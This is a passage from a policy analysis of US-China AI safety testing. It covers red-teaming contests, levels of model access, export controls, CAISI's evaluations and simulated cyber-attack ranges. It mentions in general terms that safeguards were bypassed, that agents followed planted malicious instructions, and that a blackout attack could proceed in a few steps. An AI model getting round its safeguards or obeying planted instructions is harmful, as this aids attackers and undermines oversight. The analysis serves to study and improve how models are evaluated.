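| What each side sees | Scores, and sometimes the winning methods | Tasks, settings, failed runs and how the other team handles mistakes | Little more than the other side's conclusions |
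| Chance of an unexpected attack | High, because many people try | Low to moderate | Moderate, if the testers are specialists |

Cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor. The Nevada half of the 1988 experiment cost $25 million, while the test in Singapore would need little more than ordinary computers and a few months of salaries. Gray Swan's latest contest offered $300,000 in prizes alone. For that money, a contest organiser gets many more attackers with different ideas, but learns little about how most of them worked.

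Getting approval is the greater obstacle to a joint test. In Asia Society's view, the officials who understand AI testing in each country are mostly not the ones with authority. CAISI can test American companies' models only with the companies' consent. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. A similar order would break the promise on which the exercise in Singapore depends.

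The 2024 talks in Geneva show how hard it is to get the right people together. Knight and Singer blame the talks' failure on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. Asia Society instead finds that both delegations came mainly from diplomatic and security offices and lacked the people who evaluate models.

Private institutions could begin before officials resolve this. In May 1986, two years before the Joint Verification Experiment, the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the Soviet test site. In 1987, the White House rejected a plan to expand the work under government control. But the following year, an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey began a joint programme with the Academy, and by 1993 the programme was installing stations across the former Soviet Union.

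## Access to frontier models and joint threat modelling: what competitions leave out

American scientists needed permission to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in 1986. Similarly, researchers need a developer's permission to test its AI model, unless the developer has published the parameters. Contests usually give researchers less access than any other arrangement, which limits the safety questions they can answer.

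### Four levels of access

| Access | Questions it can answer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A few chats with a codenamed model in a contest | Can strangers talk the model into misbehaving? Which entrants are good at it? | Which product has the weakness, and whether the developer later fixes it |
| Ordinary paid use | How often does a named product refuse dangerous requests, and does this change over time? | What the model could do without its filters |
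| Testing before release | How dangerous are the model's abilities, and are the safeguards ready? | Usually the parameters and the training data |
| The parameters | What could the model do if someone removed its safeguards or trained it further? | How the developer trained it, and on what |

Most closed products have two layers of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, and separate filters check the model's inputs and outputs. A paying customer who gets a refusal often can't tell which layer produced it. To find out what happens if the filters fail, a tester needs the developer to switch them off.

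Developers do this mainly for testers they have chosen. Before Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours looking for ways round its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Asia Society explains that an executive order issued that month encourages American developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before release. Unlike a contest on a published product, testing at this stage can still delay a release.

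With the parameters, a tester can also see how much more dangerous a model becomes with extra training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning (further training) its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The score on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3 (news.baeke.info, 2026). A tester who could only chat with GLM-5.2 would not have seen this potential.

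### American limits on Chinese users

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it also barred organisations that are more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models. Under this rule, a laboratory in Singapore that is 60% owned by a Chinese company cannot use Claude, but a Chinese citizen at a Canadian university can.

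According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, although some people there reach American chatbots through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Shanghai AI Lab's reports show that some Chinese researchers can still test American models, but they cannot plan a long study around access that a company may withdraw at any time.

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed a much broader restriction. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order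 an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

The order did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials how to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a program's code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws it found were minor and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, according to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on standards for releasing future models and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

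The order lasted less than three weeks, but it matters to contest organisers because it gives companies another reason to keep their best models out of red-teaming contests, or at least to insist that the results stay private. Entrants in these contests are paid to find ways round safeguards, and if Anthropic understood the government correctly, the discovery of one such workaround led to the withdrawal of a product with hundreds of millions of users.

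### Accusations of copying

Companies also worry that people querying their models are collecting answers to train other models on, a practice called distillation. In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". It recommended penalizing those who extract them illicitly.

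Researchers at the software company Graphistry made a more specific accusation in June, suggesting that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.AI did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Detailed answers from the accused companies are much harder to find than the accusations, so the public case is one-sided. Distillation is also difficult to prove from a model's answers alone, because a developer who trains on the web will pick up some of the large amount of text there that American models wrote.

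A 500-question safety test yields far too little text to train a copy of a frontier model. But a company that sees only the questions may be unable to tell a safety researcher from someone collecting answers through many accounts. Contest organisers can help by registering entrants and limiting the number of chats, as many already do.

### Chinese limits

Chinese restrictions on researchers are less well documented, but since September 2021 the rules on software flaws have prohibited people from sharing unpublished flaws they find with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese entrant who finds a flaw in an American company's product can report it to that company, but sharing it with a foreign contest organiser could be illegal.

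The Chinese government also gets information that foreigners do not. Developers who offer large language models to the public must submit security assessments to the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose registration system serves as the main form of clearance, according to Asia Society. An American researcher who wanted to compare these assessments with American ones would have to get them from the developer or the regulator.

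### What open weights allow

The Chinese limits have mattered much less for access to the models themselves, because Chinese developers have published the parameters of many of their best models, and American testers can download them without anyone's permission. Chinese researchers can download American open-weight models too, but the House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States lacks a competitive alternative at the price and performance customers want.

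Open-weight models are fairly close to the frontier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports UK AISI's finding that they trailed closed models by four to seven months in cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Entrants in a contest built on the best open-weight model can therefore study abilities that closed models have had for only a few months. That is probably close enough for research on defences, but such a contest would be less useful for finding out whether the newest closed model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

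Chinese developers may not always publish their models' parameters. In August 2026, Z.AI delayed publishing those of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. If Chinese developers start keeping their most capable models closed, American testers will face some of the barriers that Chinese researchers face now.

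### How CAISI tests Chinese models

The main American user of this open access is CAISI, which NIST now calls CAISSI after the Trump administration's change of vocabulary. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.AI did not see the test questions. CAISI used Z.AI's recommended settings and reproduced two of the company's published scores to check for mistakes. It accessed the American models through online services, with their filters switched off for the capability tests.

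Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | Available to the public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
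| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test but 36 points behind on PortBench, the private one. Developers may have trained on the public test, or rewriting programs may be harder for GLM-5.2. Z.AI cannot investigate because it does not have the PortBench tasks. It can rerun the public tests on its own model and dispute the GLM-5.2 results, but it cannot check the American models' results without access to those models with their filters off.

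Even CAISI's numbers vary a little. The joint US–British assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, later in July put GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench instead of 21.4%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the institutes gave Kimi K3 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models that they did not name, so a Chinese researcher who doubted the comparison would not know which models to test.

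To combine many tests into one score, CAISI uses a method from educational testing. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) assumed that model i solves task j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. It converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are

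10^(460/400) ≈ 14

times as high. On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, but DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a gap of about two months. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which guards against picking unfavourable ones, but two of the nine were not public. CAISI also chose to give equal weight to cyber skills, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and different weights would give a different lag.

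### Criticism of the evaluations

American officials have made it easy for Chinese readers to suspect the motive. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow planted malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In NIST's announcement of the results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

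Published Chinese criticism of CAISI's methods is hard to find, but similar American work has drawn criticism. In September 2026, the Chinese magazine 文化纵横 translated a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that wants the Commerce Department to assess every major Chinese model within 72 hours of release. In *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the magazine's editors call the report a product of confrontational thinking and argue that such "security threats" are ultimately used to lobby for suppressing China. They object to how Americans would use the findings but do not offer measurements of their own.

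CAISI also publishes results that favour Chinese developers, which is some evidence that it measures honestly. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But Asia Society considers CAISI a politically awkward partner for China because of its link to assessments that are sometimes politicised, and adds that American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

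Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot properly assess a system without access to it, which people in Washington easily take as a demand for sensitive technology. The researchers are right about questions that can only be studied with a model's filters off or its parameters available. They need much less access to study how often a product refuses a request, or to develop a defence on an open-weight model. Requesting each kind of access separately would make some of the requests easier to grant.

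### Why threat modelling does not fit a contest

Researchers with full access to a model would still need a threat model to understand how someone might use it to cause a disaster. Most of the information needed to build one is about the target and the attacker.

Take a criminal group that wants to cause a long blackout with AI's help. In very general terms, it has to get into a power company's office network, reach the systems that control the grid, understand them well enough to interrupt supply, and keep the power off despite the company's repairs. Suppose its chances at these four steps are 60%, 20%, 10% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. These are invented numbers. The chance of a long blackout is then

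0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.006,

or 0.6%. If AI raises the first chance to 90%, the total becomes 0.9%. If it instead raises the third chance from 10% to 40%, the total becomes 2.4%. A contest about breaking into office networks would measure the first kind of help and miss the one that matters more.

To know which step matters most, the analyst needs information about the grid, such as how the company separates its networks and how quickly it can repair damage. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are interested in attacking it and what those groups can already do. An American expert could hardly share such facts with a Chinese colleague, particularly after the revelations, mentioned by Asia Society, of Chinese cyber operations against critical American infrastructure. Chinese experts would have similar reasons not to share facts about their own grid.

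An organiser would not know how to score the entries either. In Singapore's second challenge, organisers could check whether a participant had found the secret string, but a threat model describes an attack that has not happened, so there is no right answer to compare it with. Experts could judge its plausibility, but this would reward persuasive writing and agreement with what the judges already believed. Waiting for real attacks wouldn't help much. If 100 similar companies each faced one attempt a year, a 0.6% chance of a long blackout per attempt would mean an average of 0.6 long blackouts a year, and a 2.4% chance would mean 2.4. It would take several years to tell which estimate was closer, and by then the companies might have fixed the weakness, perhaps because of the threat model.

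Publishing a threat model reduces its value because it shows attackers which steps to concentrate on and which ones the defender has overlooked. Publishing a software flaw before it is repaired also helps attackers. Z.AI said it had worked with Chinese security teams to find 2,436 flaws with GLM-5.3. It had disclosed 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 under embargo, according to news.baeke.info. A software maker can often repair a flaw in weeks, while a weakness in a grid's design may last for decades. Governments also keep such information from their own citizens. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee's public report on Chinese models has a classified annex.

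Prizes would make matters worse. A contest for the best plan to cause a blackout would encourage thousands of people to devise one, and the organiser would hold a collection of plans that criminals and intelligence services would want to steal.

### Invented scenarios and simulated networks

A contest organiser could reply that a third party could build a simulated grid instead of using a real one. Teams from both countries would attack or defend it with AI agents, and a program would record whether the power failed. This would give the contest a clear way to score teams without requiring anyone to reveal a weakness in a real grid.

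Such environments already exist. The Last Ones, which the British and American institutes used to test Kimi K3, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The security firm Irregular ran similar tests, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

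These results are useful evidence about what an AI agent can do, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a real company. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that The Last Ones has no active defenders, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains a path that its designers built for the attacker. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The nine failures had no consequences in the simulation, but a real company might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out.

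Organisers could add defenders and alarms, but they would still have to decide how alert the defenders are and which weaknesses to include. The accurate answers are in the power company's files, and using them would expose the company. If organisers invent the answers instead, the contest measures skill on an invented grid. A more realistic simulation is also better for training attacking agents, a danger that RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) identifies in cyber tests generally.

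A simulation also leaves out the attackers' motives. It can show that an agent is able to cause a blackout, but not whether a criminal group would prefer to demand a ransom, or how a government would interpret the attack. Teams could discuss these questions in an exercise about a fictional country, but their answers would depend on what they were willing to reveal about their own governments.

The two countries could still share threat-modelling methods. NIST is inviting public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people could do without it. American and Chinese teams could practise such a method on the same fictional power company, compare which steps each considered most dangerous, and debate why. Each team could then apply the method to a real grid at home and keep the results secret.
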